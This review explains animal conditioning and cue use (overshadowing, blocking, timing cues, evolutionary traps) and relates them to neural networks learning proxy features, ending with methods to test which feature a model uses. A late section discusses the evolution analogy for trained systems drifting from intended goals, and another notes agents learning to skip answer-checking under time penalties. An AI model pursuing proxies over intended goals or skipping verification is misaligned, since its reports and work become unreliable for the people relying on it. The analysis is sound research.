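In a conditioning experiment, an animal or a person repeatedly receives a cue, such as a tone, followed by an outcome, such as food or an electric shock. The experimenter then presents the cue alone and measures responses such as salivating, licking or freezing to gauge how strongly the learner anticipates the outcome.

Conditioning experiments can separate properties that went together in most of the experiments with artificial agents. An experimenter can make a tone louder, let it fail to predict food on some trials, or lengthen the delay between the tone and the food, while keeping everything else the same.

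### Intensity and overshadowing

When two cues always come together before an outcome, often only one of them becomes a signal for it, which is called overshadowing. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, traces this finding to Pavlov, who related it to differences in the cues' intensity and kind. For example, a loud tone can overshadow a faint light, even though the light predicts the outcome just as well and would have become a signal if it had come without the tone.

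The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains this by assuming that all the cues on a trial contribute to a single prediction. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, give the change in a cue's strength as

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between the cue and the outcome, and ΣV is the total strength of the cues present on that trial. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. α is the cue's salience (how much attention it attracts), which increases with intensity, and β depends on the outcome. This is the delta rule for cues that are either present or absent.

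If α × β is 0.4 for the tone and 0.1 for the light, the tone gains four times as much associative strength as the light on every trial, because the same error applies to both cues.

| Trials | Tone, with light | Light, with tone | Light alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| many | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

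Learning stops when the two strengths add up to 1, which leaves the tone with 0.8 and the light with 0.2. The total prediction is perfect as long as the cues appear together, so the uneven division affects the learner's predictions only when one cue appears without the other.

Two findings don't fit this account. According to the rule, the light gains 0.10 on the first trial with or without the tone, so a single pairing can't produce overshadowing. Sosa and Treviño cite experiments in which rats, after one pairing of a compound cue with shock, showed less fear of either cue alone than of the compound. But this could be because either cue alone differs from what the rats had experienced. The second finding is harder to reconcile with the rule. When experimenters repeatedly present the dominant cue without the outcome, responses to the overshadowed cue can recover without further training on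 that cue, so the animals had apparently learned more about it than their behaviour showed.

### Equal intensity, unequal activity

A cue's physical intensity doesn't fully determine how available it is. In *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy*, Ceballo, Bourg and colleagues (2019) chose three short sounds that were equally loud and that mice detected equally well, but one evoked less than half as much activity in the auditory cortex as the other two. They recorded this activity in mice that were only listening, so it measures availability independently of what the animals later learned.

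Other mice had to lick after one sound but not after another. They quickly learned to lick after the first, so the time they needed to learn the task depended mainly on the second. Across five pairs of sounds, the phase in which performance improved lasted longer when the second sound evoked less activity than the first. The length of the period before any improvement varied a lot between mice, but not systematically with the sounds.

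To test whether the amount of activity causes such differences, Ceballo and colleagues replaced the sounds with spots of light that directly activated neurons in the cortex. The signal to lick combined a "go" spot with a common spot, and the signal to refrain combined a "stop" spot with the same common spot. A mouse can solve this task equally well by licking only when it detects the go spot or by licking at any signal unless it detects the stop spot.

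The experimenters doubled the diameter of the stop spot for six mice and of the go spot for seven others. After training, they presented the common spot alone. Mice trained with the larger stop spot licked 84% of the time, while those trained with the larger go spot licked 2% of the time. The larger, more available spot therefore determined which of two equally accurate rules the mice learned. The mice were right on about 95% of ordinary trials, so their performance in the task could not have revealed which rule they had learned.

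### Highlighted cues and helpful companions

People also learn more about cues that stand out. Arunkumar, Rothermund and colleagues (2022), in *Being in the Know*, asked people to judge whether digits were odd or even. A circle of eight letters appeared before each digit, and two of the letters each predicted the answer 90% of the time. One was red, and the other was blue like the remaining six. Across two experiments with 137 participants, people learned more about the red letter than about the blue one, and this difference depended on their noticing the rule. Nobody was trained on the blue letter without the red one, so the red letter may have suppressed learning about the blue one, or the blue letter may have been hard to notice among six others of the same colour.

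Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay (2023), in *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*, trained people to predict an outcome from colours, from Chinese characters they could not read, and from pairs of the two. How long people saw the cues generally did not affect overshadowing, but when they had only one second, they learned mainly about the colour. A feature that takes longer to process is at a disadvantage when time is short, even if people can use it when given more time.

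A salient cue can also strengthen learning about a weaker cue presented with it. Alcalá and colleagues cite examples from animal studies of taste aversion, fear and navigation. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this effect from simple pairings, because a second cue that predicts the outcome always reduces the error that drives learning about the weaker one. One possible explanation is that the animal joins the two cues into a single unit. Theories of learning have not reliably predicted when cues will compete and when one will strengthen learning about the other, so we can't predict a strong cue's effect on a weak one from intensity alone.

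### A better or earlier predictor

How much an animal learns about a cue also depends on how well the cues presented with it predict the outcome. Allan Wagner and colleagues demonstrated this in 1968 with a design that *The fate of redundant cues* applies to rats. All animals receive a cue X in two combinations, AX and BX. For one group, the outcome always follows AX and never follows BX, so A and B are enough to predict it. For the other group, the outcome follows each combination half of the time. X precedes the outcome equally often in both groups, but animals in the first group respond to X less. This is called the relative validity effect.

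If all three cues are equally salient and start at zero, the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts a difference in X's strength between the two groups only when animals learn faster from trials with the outcome than from trials without it. X is present on every trial and changes whenever A or B does, by the same amount, so X = A + B throughout. In the first group, learning stops when A + X = 1 and B + X = 0, which gives X a strength of 1/3. In the second group, if animals learn equally fast from both kinds of trial, each combination settles at ½ on average, which also gives X a strength of 1/3. If they learn twice as fast from trials with the outcome, X ends at about 0.44 in the second group and still at 1/3 in the first.

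In blocking, learning about one cue first reduces learning about a cue added later. Leon Kamin repeatedly followed one cue with a shock, then added a second cue and continued to give shocks. The animals learned little about the second cue, even though a shock always followed it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the first cue already had a strength of 1, so no prediction error remained to strengthen the second. Similarly, a feature of the first goal reduced what Brown and Young's maze agents learned about a new feature of the second goal.

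Blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest. Sosa and Treviño describe 15 experiments with mice and rats that all failed to reproduce it. A defender of the effect replied that many of these experiments used unsuitable cues. For example, rodents notice tones more readily than lights, so a light does not easily block a tone, and any blocking is hard to detect when responses are already low. Both sides now accept that the salience of the cues probably affects the result. *Relative salience versus relative validity* (2014) reports two studies in which salience also affected blocking in people.

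The two effects are also difficult to explain together. If trials with A alone and with AX both end in the outcome, the rule gives X a final strength of 0, which is less than the 1/3 it gets in Wagner's first group. But animals have responded more to the blocked cue than to the cue trained as in Wagner's first group. This finding, called the redundancy effect, is evidence that the rule gets the size of some kinds of competition wrong, even when it correctly predicts that cues will compete.

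### Intensity against reliability

According to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, intensity can outweigh reliability, but only temporarily. Overshadowing can't show this because both cues are equally reliable. Suppose instead that food always follows the tone and light together but never the tone alone, and that the two kinds of trial alternate. With the same learning rates as before, the strengths change as follows.

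| Pairs of trials | Tone | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| many | 0 | 1 |

The tone is the stronger cue at first because its association is learned faster, but it gradually loses strength on trials where it predicts the outcome wrongly. As in the earlier delta-rule example with cues of unequal reliability, an intense cue keeps its advantage only if the cues are redundant or training is short.

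Animals sometimes favour intense cues more than the rule predicts. In *Loss of Control by a Less Valid or by a Less Salient Stimulus*, Hall, Mackintosh, Goodall and Dal Martello (1977) first trained animals with a faint cue alone, then paired it with a more salient cue before each reward or shock. In two experiments with pigeons and one with rats, the faint cue lost some of its control over behaviour, although the reward or shock had always followed it. Under the rule, its strength should have stayed at 1, because there was no prediction error to change it. Perhaps the more salient cue drew attention away from the faint one. But the new cue was just as reliable during the second stage, so switching to it didn't make the animals' predictions worse.

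*A combinatorial set of 3,125 cartoon characters based on five attributes* describes a closer test of intensity against reliability, in which people had to learn how much each attribute of a cartoon character counted towards a judgement. For some participants, the most important attributes were also the most noticeable, and for others they were not. The first group learned these weights much better and made more accurate judgements. The groups didn't clearly differ in how fast they improved, though, so we can't tell whether the second group would have caught up with longer training.

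In other experiments, people still used two equally reliable cues unequally after hundreds of trials. In *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, Edgell, Neace and colleagues asked students to diagnose imaginary patients from the colour, shape and size of a figure. In one condition, shape and size each indicated the correct disease 70% of the time, independently of each other, and colour was irrelevant. Each relevant cue raised or lowered the probability of a disease by 20 percentage points. By the end of 400 trials, shape moved the students' answers by 13 points and size by 6.

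The simple error-correcting rule would eventually give these two cues equal weight, because neither can account for what the other predicts. But students could use them unequally without losing accuracy. The two cues agreed on half of the trials, and on those their shared answer was right 90% of the time. On the other half, both diseases were equally likely. The best possible accuracy was therefore 70%, which a student could also reach by following shape alone. Students who cared only about accuracy had no reason to correct the imbalance.

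Edgell and colleagues also found that salience depends on how a cue relates to the outcome. The diseases were called X and O, and circles usually indicated O. When the experimenters reversed this, so that circles usually indicated X, shape moved answers by 3 points instead of 13 in the same condition. Colour and size showed no such effect.

Researchers disagree about why salience has lasting effects in people. In *A model of probabilistic category learning*, Kruschke and Johansen (1999) attribute them to limited attention, which salient cues draw away from others. They found that a more salient but irrelevant word reduced people's use of a relevant one. Edgell's group had earlier found no such effect with geometric figures, and proposed instead that people misremember less salient cues. If a cue is right 70% of the time but a person misremembers it on a fifth of trials, it will seem right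 only 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. Preferring the more noticeable cue would then be reasonable, given what that person remembers.

### The gap between cue and outcome

Animals usually learn less about a cue the longer they have to wait for the outcome. Escobar and Miller (2004), in *A Review of the Empirical Laws of Basic Learning in Pavlovian Conditioning*, report that as the gap between cue and outcome increases from zero, responding usually rises briefly, then falls until it disappears. The initial rise may occur because a cue that arrives together with the outcome gives the animal nothing to anticipate.

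The longest delay between cue and outcome that still allows learning depends on the task. In eyelid conditioning, where an animal or person learns to blink before something touches or irritates the eye, the cue must begin less than a second before the outcome. The effect of a delay also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. A ten-second delay may prevent learning if food comes every 20 seconds but matter little if it comes every ten minutes.

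An earlier cue can make a later one redundant, even though these findings suggest that the cue closest to the outcome should have the advantage. In a 1962 experiment, rats received two signals before food, one starting shortly before the other. For one group, the first signal already predicted food, so the second added no information. For another group, the first signal also sometimes appeared without food, so only the second reliably predicted it. The experimenters then measured how much the rats would work to produce each signal without food. The first group worked less for the second signal than the other group did.

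A follow-up by the same laboratory suggested that calling one cue informative and another redundant makes sense only if they precede the reward by similar intervals. If the first cue comes much earlier, the long delay may outweigh the advantage of being informative, so the earliest reliable cue need not be the one an animal relies on.

Taste aversion is an exception to the usual pattern, because animals can learn to avoid a taste that preceded illness by several hours. Eelen mentions gaps of up to 24 hours. In an experiment published in 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water and turned on a light and a noise whenever they drank. They then made some rats ill with X-rays or a poison and gave others an electric shock. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

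This reversal depended on the match between the type of cue and the type of outcome. The intensity and timing of the cues can't explain it, since both groups experienced the same combination of cues. Eelen considers the original experiment's methods weak, but other researchers have independently reproduced the effect. Escobar and Miller attribute such predispositions to link certain cues with certain outcomes partly to natural selection, though an animal's own experience can change them.

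### Sooner food or more food

Delay can affect which reward an animal chooses as well as what it learns about a cue. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food or faster information*, Wittek, Sayin and colleagues (2024) offered twelve pigeons pairs of coloured keys. If a pigeon didn't peck, each option led to a one-in-three chance of food after 12 seconds. Pecking one key shortened the wait, pecking another made food more likely, and pecking the third gave an earlier signal of whether food was coming.

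Hungry pigeons chose the shorter wait most often. Choosing it over more likely food cut the wait from 12 seconds to an average of 6.7, but left the chance of food at one in three. Choosing more likely food raised that chance to 65%, with the wait still 12 seconds. Counting the pause between trials, which averaged 30 seconds, choosing more likely food gave about 70% more food per minute.

A pigeon that discounts future food at a constant rate would prefer the first option only if each second of delay reduced the food's value by more than about 12%. Such steep discounting is possible, but effort may also have mattered, because the pigeons pecked about 10 times to shorten the wait and about 21 times to make food more likely. The preference was modest when the two options appeared together, and well-fed pigeons showed no clear preference.

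The pigeons were choosing between rewards, so their preference for early food doesn't show that they would trust an early cue over a more reliable one. The key that gave information sooner is more relevant to that question, and the pigeons chose it least often overall. They had little to gain from it, since it changed neither the amount of food nor the wait.

### What carries over to trained networks

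Animals and trained networks learn by the same error-correcting rule, at least approximately. In a linear model trained with squared error, a feature's contribution grows with the square of its signal, so learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1 correspond to one signal being twice as large as the other. If the two features always occur together, the larger one should end up with 80% of the credit. The experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, in which networks favoured colour over equally reliable cues, have the same design as an overshadowing experiment.

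Other results depend on processes that the delta rule leaves out. A network with random weights has no evolved predisposition to connect tastes with illness, although its architecture or pretraining may make some features easier to use than others. Animals also learn which cues deserve attention. Sosa and Treviño describe theories in which a cue's α rises when it predicts important outcomes and falls when the animal encounters it repeatedly without consequence. A linear model trained with squared error would not show the loss of control that Hall and colleagues found, because the faint cue had left no error to correct. With cross-entropy, the new cue could still gain strength, but the faint one would not lose any unless something like a penalty on large weights reduced it.

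The amount of training also differs. An animal may learn to avoid a taste after one illness, while a network may train on the same examples hundreds of times. An animal's preference for an intense cue after a few trials may therefore correspond to an early stage of a network's training, before the network has learned to rely as much on the more reliable feature.

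## Cue use in the wild: the cost of information and the need for it in time

In most conditioning experiments, the animal receives the cues without any effort. A wild animal often has to spend time or energy to observe a cue, and it may have to act before the most reliable one appears, so a less reliable cue can be the right one to use.

Suppose an animal gains 10 from a correct choice and nothing from a wrong one. A free cue that is right 75% of the time yields 7.5 on average. A cue that is right 90% of the time but costs 2 to observe yields 9 − 2 = 7, so the animal should use the free cue and accept more mistakes. The more accurate cue adds 15 percentage points of accuracy, which justifies its cost only if a correct choice is worth more than 2 / 0.15, or about 13.3.

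What the animal already knows also matters. If one of two options is right 80% of the time, an animal that always chooses it earns 8, more than it would by following either cue.

### Paying to check

Biologists have argued that animal signals must be honest because only a strong animal can keep up a demanding display. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, reply that a demanding display is often demanding to assess as well. A red deer stag defending a group of females roars slowly at first, which is a poor guide to his strength. A challenger can find out how fast the stag can roar only by roaring back at full rate, which may exhaust them both. Female sage grouse prefer males that attend the display ground regularly, so the females have to keep coming back too.

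Where full assessment takes a lot of effort and adds little, Dawkins and Guilford expect animals to rely on a sign that is easier to assess but less reliable, such as a patch of plumage that usually goes with high rank. Weak birds can then gain by wearing the patch, but occasional checks keep such cheats rare. Suppose a check uses 1 unit of energy and exposing a cheat wins disputed food that supplies 10. Checking then gains energy on average once more than 10% of the birds with the patch are cheats. If the food supplies only 2 units, the threshold rises to 50%. This fits a field result they cite, in which birds respected the patches more when food was scattered than when it was clumped. But a bird can also leave scattered food more easily and feed elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence for their explanation.

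*Optimal assessment of multiple cues* (Fawcett and Johnstone, 2003) models a female who can judge each male by two cues that differ in accuracy and cost. In the model, she should sometimes give priority to the less accurate cue, and which cue matters more depends on how common good males are.

As a simplified example, suppose a female can glance at a male's colour at a cost of 0.5 units, or watch his whole display at a cost of 2 units and learn his quality for certain. Every good male has the right colour, but so do a third of the poor ones. If 10 males in 100 are good, watching all of them costs 200 units. Glancing first costs 50 and leaves 40 males to watch, for a total of 130, and she misses no good male. If 90 in 100 are good, glancing first leaves about 93 to watch and raises the total to about 237, so she should skip the glance.

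Some animals use different cues at different stages of a choice. *Evolution and function of multimodal courtship displays* (Mitoyen, Quigley and Fusani, 2019) describes fiddler crabs in which females use one signal to pick which males to inspect and another to decide between them. A test of the first signal alone would suggest that the females rely on a poor cue to choose a mate, although they use it only to pick which males to inspect.

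### Cues that arrive before the food

The most reliable cue can come too late to use. Many songbirds feed their young on caterpillars, which are abundant for only a short time in spring. Breeding succeeds best if the nestlings are hungriest then, but the parents have to prepare to breed, lay the eggs and incubate them weeks earlier, when they cannot yet observe how much food there will be.

They therefore need a cue available in advance. Walker, Meléndez-Fernández and colleagues (2019), in *Global climate change and invariable photoperiods*, explain why so many birds and mammals use day length. It is the same on a given date every year, so it reliably indicates the season. It is a pure proxy, because it has no direct effect on survival or reproduction and is useful only for predicting things that do. But it cannot indicate whether this year's spring will be early or late. In the standard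 account, day length determines the period in which birds can breed, and other cues, such as temperature, adjust the date within it.

McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2011), in *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes*, calculate what an imperfect cue costs. Let T\* be the best date in a given year and T the date on which the animal acts. The model assumes that the loss in fitness grows with the square of the error:

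loss = K × (T − T\*)²

K is a constant. Without a cue, the animal does best to act on the average best date, μ<sub>T</sub>. With a cue *c*, such as the date on which the temperature first passes some threshold, and if both dates follow a joint normal distribution, the best response is

T = μ<sub>T</sub> + ρ × (σ<sub>T</sub> / σ<sub>C</sub>) × (c − μ<sub>C</sub>)

where ρ is the correlation between the cue and the best date, μ<sub>C</sub> is the cue's average, and σ<sub>T</sub> and σ<sub>C</sub> are the standard deviations. The average loss that remains is

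K × σ<sub>T</sub>² × (1 − ρ²)

A cue with a correlation of 0.5 therefore removes only a quarter of the loss, while one with a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%. Two cues that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the best date, but are uncorrelated with each other, together remove 72% of the loss, compared with 36% for either alone. McNamara and colleagues suggest that animals should use several cues for the activities that matter most. Migrating geese, for example, use both day length and temperature, giving them different weights at each stage of the journey.

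The same formula can compare an early cue with a better one that comes later. Suppose the best date has a standard deviation of 5 days and K is 1. An early cue with a correlation of 0.5 leaves a loss of 25 × 0.75 = 18.75, and a later one with a correlation of 0.9 leaves 25 × 0.19 = 4.75. If waiting for the later cue makes the bird *d* days late every year, this adds *d*² to its loss. The weaker early cue is therefore the better choice if *d* is more than √14, or about 3.7 days.

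### Committing early in life

Some animals use early cues to set how they will develop for the rest of their lives. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* (Frankenhuis, Nettle and Dall, 2019) reviews models of when this benefits the animal. The early cues have to be reliable, conditions have to stay similar until adulthood, and remaining flexible must have some disadvantage, since otherwise the animal could keep adjusting. If conditions in successive years have a correlation of 0.9 and each year's conditions depend directly only on the previous year's, the correlation is 0.81 after two years but only 0.35 after ten. An early commitment would then suit an animal that matures in two years much better than one that matures in ten.

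Few researchers have measured whether natural environments meet these conditions. Frankenhuis and colleagues cite a review of 58 experiments in which the parents' environment affected the offspring. Only seven provided or cited data on whether parents' conditions in the wild predicted those of their offspring.

Natural selection may have favoured a loss of flexibility in animals because early conditions tend to persist. Networks can also lose plasticity, but this is usually a side effect of training and can happen whether or not the early data resemble the later data.

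### A cue after the climate changes

When the environment changes, animals at first keep responding to a cue as they did before. McNamara and colleagues split the resulting change in fitness into two parts. The first comes from the change in the cue's predictive power and would affect even an animal that responded to the new conditions in the best possible way. The second comes from the outdated response and would disappear if the animal adjusted to the new relationship between the cue and the best date.

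If the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, including the standard deviation of 5 days, the average loss rises by 18, from 4.75 to 22.75. Of this increase, 14 comes from the cue's lower predictive power and 4 from the outdated response. For a trained model in new conditions, retraining could remove only the part due to the outdated response.

If only the averages shift, the cue predicts the best date as well as before, and all of the extra loss comes from the outdated response. In the next table, the best date moves 10 days earlier, and both the cue and the best date have a standard deviation of 5 days.

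| Shift in the cue | Extra loss, correlation 0.5 | Extra loss, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 |
| 10 days earlier | 25 | 1 |
| 20 days earlier | 0 | 64 |

An animal responds strongly to a cue that has a correlation of 0.9 with the best date to act. The strong response helps if the cue and the best date shift by the same amount, but it does harm if the cue shifts much further, because the animal then acts too early. A cue that was highly reliable in the old conditions can therefore still lead to a large loss in the new ones.

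The first row describes animals that rely on day length alone. McNamara and colleagues cite long-distance migrants that use day length to time their spring departure. The best time to arrive at their European breeding grounds has changed, and their populations have declined.

Great tits have done much better. López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population*, analysed more than 12,000 breeding attempts in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, from 1965 to 2023. The average temperature between mid-February and early June rose by 1.88°C over those years. The birds' laying date moved 16.5 days earlier, and the peak of winter moth caterpillars, an important food for the nestlings, moved about 16 days earlier. Because the birds laid earlier, the temperature during laying hardly changed and stayed close to the level at which they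 raised the most young.

It is not clear which cues made this possible. Temperature and the opening of tree buds are candidates, but captive great tits respond differently from wild ones to the same temperatures. In the model, a bird that relied on a single cue with a correlation of 0.5 with the best date would follow half of the shift if both moved by the same number of standard deviations. The tits followed all of it, so they probably have a better cue or combine several, though a weak cue that moved further than the food peak could have produced the same result.

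Starlings may use mid-winter temperature as a cue for when to lay. Williams, Bourgeon and colleagues (2015), in *Mid-winter temperatures, not spring temperatures, predict breeding phenology in the European starling*, recorded 994 first nests in British Columbia over 13 years. The temperature from 8 January to 22 February, about 50 to 90 days before laying, accounted for 89% of the variation between years in the average laying date. The temperature in the last week or two before laying had no detectable effect. The researchers had expected the temperature in the last month before laying to matter most, because a cue usually becomes less informative the longer the gap before its consequences.

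The 89% figure leaves out one unusual year. With all 13 years included, the best period accounted for 53%. Williams and colleagues also searched every period of 10 to 80 days between January and March, more than 3,000 overlapping periods, so some would have matched 13 yearly averages well by chance. If the relationship is real, it may reflect the starlings' food more than the weather itself. A warm winter could speed the growth of the crane fly larvae they eat, but nobody knows how the birds would detect this. In another study, captive starlings changed their laying dates when experimenters heated or cooled their nest boxes from late March, which suggests later temperatures can matter too.

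### Evolutionary traps

An evolutionary trap arises when a sudden human change to the environment makes a formerly useful response harmful. For example, mayflies find water partly by the horizontally polarised light its surface reflects. Dry asphalt can reflect light in the same way, so mayflies lay eggs on it, and the eggs die. The cue is as easy to detect as before and still triggers the response, but it no longer indicates water.

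In the timing model, following an old cue can become worse than using none. Suppose an animal has adapted to a cue with a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation then falls to zero. The animal still shifts its date with the cue, which now only adds error. If the best date has a standard deviation of 5 days, the animal's average loss is 45.25, compared with 25 for one that ignores the cue and acts on the same date every year.

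Winter moths fell into a timing trap, at least under the broad definition that McNamara and colleagues use. They lay their eggs on bare branches in early winter, and the caterpillars need to hatch just as the oak leaves appear. van Dis, Salis and Visser (2024), in *Temperature has an overriding role compared to photoperiod*, tested which cue determines the hatching date. They split each female's eggs between two treatments that copied the temperatures of a cold year and a warm year, with an average difference of 1.36°C. The eggs in the warm treatment hatched about 20 days earlier. Shifting the day length by four weeks changed the hatching date by at most 2.5 days, and small unintended differences in temperature could explain even that.

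In the Netherlands, warmer winters and springs had made moth caterpillars hatch more than 10 days before the oak leaves emerged. Temperature was still an informative cue, but the moths' response to it had become too strong. Caterpillars that hatched later had an advantage, and the population evolved a response to temperature that brought hatching closer to leaf emergence. The trap was temporary because the moths differed genetically in their response and the penalty for hatching early was severe.

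An animal can also follow an old cue when newer evidence is right beside it. In spider mites, the first male to mate with a female fathers most of her offspring, so virgin females are much more valuable to males than mated ones. In *Fake news?*, Rodrigues and Magalhaes placed males with virgin or mated females on surfaces that carried traces of either kind. How often the males tried to mate depended only on the traces, not on whether the female present had mated. According to the paper, such mismatches can arise when some cues last longer than others. This mismatch isn't an evolutionary trap in the strict sense, because humans did not cause it, but the males make the same kind of mistake.

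### Reliable and unreliable cues for seed beetles

In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025) varied the reliability of a cue given to seed beetles. Females lay their eggs on beans and avoid beans that already carry eggs, because the larvae compete for food. The experimenters placed groups of females in an arena where they had to pass beans with two to four eggs of a rival species to reach a patch of clean ones. Shortly before each of five visits to the arena, some groups received five clean beans, which correctly indicated that clean beans were available. Others received five beans with more than ten eggs each, which made the arena seem worse than it was, and the rest received nothing.

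The beetles with the reliable cue found the clean patch sooner, improved more from visit to visit and laid a larger share of their eggs there. But the two cues also differed in content. Clean beans may have encouraged the females to search, and heavily infested ones may have made lightly infested beans seem acceptable by comparison. The experiment also did not test a reliable cue against one that was easier to detect, so it can't show which a beetle would follow.

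The reliable cue also partly hid the effects of harmful genes. Caddy and colleagues compared inbred beetles, in which harmful recessive genes take effect, with outcrossed ones. They estimated that these genes reduced the number of surviving offspring by 64% without a cue, 60% with the unreliable cue and 48% with the reliable one. Mothers with good information placed their eggs where there was less competition, and weak larvae survived better there. Natural selection would therefore remove such genes more slowly in a predictable environment, and their effects would reappear if the environment became unpredictable.

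### The analogy with human evolution

Some AI safety researchers, including Hubinger and colleagues, see human evolution as a large-scale case of a learner adopting proxies. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure this by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an individual's offspring and the help it gives to others who carry the same genes. People do not generally try to maximise this quantity. They want food, sex and the company of their children, which were early and easily detected signs of reproductive success for their ancestors. Contraception now allows people to have sex without having children.

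An animal could never have used fitness itself as a cue, because the number of its surviving descendants is known only after it has made all its choices. Animals could therefore evolve responses only to things they could detect in time. An image classifier is different because the intended feature is usually in the picture. A system that has to act for someone's long-term benefit is more like the animal, because the benefit may appear long after training has scored the action.

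One objection to the analogy is that the target of selection is a trait, and fitness only measures how strongly selection favours it. In one worked example, a breeder who likes light-coloured moths lets all the light ones breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The gene variant for light colour then leaves 45 copies for each copy in the parents, and the variant for dark colour leaves 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, but the breeder was selecting for lightness. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air became cleaner.

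According to this objection, people still have the drives that selection gave them. These always included a wish to have and raise children as well as a wish for sex, and foraging societies limited the size of their families long before modern contraception. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them. If so, a system that developers consistently train towards one goal might keep that goal more reliably than people have kept theirs.

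Defenders of the analogy reply that each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, so reproduction describes what selection favoured better than any single colour does. Training can also have a fixed aim and changing intermediate targets. A program that learns Go by playing against other versions of itself is always rewarded for winning, but a tactic stops earning reward once its opponents learn to counter it. The defenders add that their argument requires only that people's old drives have different consequences in new conditions, not that people have lost those drives.

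Much of the disagreement comes from not separating a weak claim from a strong one. The objection is compatible with the weak claim, that a behaviour may stop serving its original purpose when conditions change. The strong claim is that a trained system's behaviour will depart from that purpose almost beyond recognition. Human evolution is poor evidence for the strong claim because it is a single case, and most people still want children. The field studies support the weak claim. Great tits kept up with the timing of their food, while mayflies that lay on asphalt lose their eggs, which suggests that the size of the failure depends on how the cue and the target change.

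### What a network pays

A standard image classifier needs no extra step to observe the reliable feature, and it does the same amount of computation for every picture, so using the grass to identify a particular cow saves no observation or computation. Using the animal instead mainly requires the training to recognise it, along with the layers and weights that recognition takes up.

The animal in the first example incurs a cost of 2 for every choice, so the comparison remains 7.5 to 7 no matter how many choices it makes. A network incurs most of the cost of learning a feature only once, so more data can make the intended feature worthwhile, as in the description-length formula.

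An agent that uses tools takes time to search, run tests or open files, and its training may penalise long runs or discount later rewards. If a correct answer earns 10 and checking it carries a penalty of 2, an agent with the same two cues will earn more by not checking, and further training will reinforce that habit. Its developers could change this by reducing the penalty to less than 1.5 or by making a correct answer worth more than 13.3.

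## How to test which feature a model uses

Before developers collect new data or change a penalty, they need to know which feature a model relies on. To find out, they need a test that separates the proxy from the intended feature. This method is older than machine learning. Steinmann and colleagues recount the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but had learned to read people's facial expressions, and could not answer when it couldn't see a human face. The question and the questioner's reaction had always occurred together, and hiding the face separated them.

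### Choosing and measuring the candidates

The tester starts by listing the features that could produce the model's answers. People who know how the data was produced can help, because many proxies come from equipment, sites or habits. Steinmann and colleagues mention models that predicted product quality in sheet metal manufacturing from the speed of production instead of the forces applied to the metal. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) notes that most ImageNet pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, also show the person holding it. Examples that the model gets wrong with high confidence can suggest other features to test.

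The tester next measures each candidate's reliability by drawing a random sample of the training data, recording what each feature indicates and counting how often it matches the label. With 400 examples, a measured reliability of 90% is uncertain by about 3 points either way. The tester should count separately for each label. If 95% of X-rays show healthy lungs, a rule that always answers "healthy" is right 95% of the time but misses every case of disease. In the Waterbirds training set, the background doesn't match the bird in 184 of 3,682 pictures of landbirds and 56 of 1,113 pictures of waterbirds, which is 5% of each.

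A tester should measure a feature's availability independently of what the trained model does. One way is to fit a linear decoder to the network's activity before training, or before fine-tuning if the network is pretrained. The result depends on the network and the layer, so a tester should compare candidate features at the same layer of the same network. Hermann and Lampinen used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. In an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, their decoder identified either letter over 60% of the time from the last convolutional layer, but less often from later layers. In an untrained ResNet-50, the figure was about 25%. Guessing would be right 4.3% of the time.

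Lim and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel instead and calculate

A = g<sup>T</sup>Kg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

Here g lists the labels that a feature would give to a sample of examples, K is the network's kernel for that sample, and the double bars stand for overall size. A is high if the feature resembles the patterns that the network learns fastest. Lim and colleagues calculated A from 500 pictures. In pictures of digits where a small patch served as the proxy, A rose as they enlarged the patch. They warn that A can miss a proxy when a stronger one dominates the labels.

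The third option is to train a new network on data in which only one candidate feature predicts the label, and to count how many examples the network needs. Marty and colleagues did this to estimate description lengths. This option takes the most computation but gives the closest estimate of how hard the feature is to learn. For a large pretrained model, fine-tuning on such data takes less computation than training from scratch.

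These measurements help the tester decide which proxies to test first. The model is most likely to use proxies that are nearly as reliable as the intended feature and much easier to extract.

### A conflict test with 200 cases

Suppose a model follows the proxy in 150 of 200 cases where the proxy and the intended feature indicate different answers. That is 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 81%. The model clearly relies more on the proxy than on the intended feature for these inputs.

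The proxy should indicate "yes" in half of the 200 cases and "no" in the other half. If it indicated "yes" in all of them, a model that outputs "yes" 75% of the time for some other reason would get the same score. The tester also needs control cases, edited in the same way but with both features in agreement. If the model gets 30% of the controls wrong, the editing has probably damaged the inputs, and the 75% score is hard to interpret.

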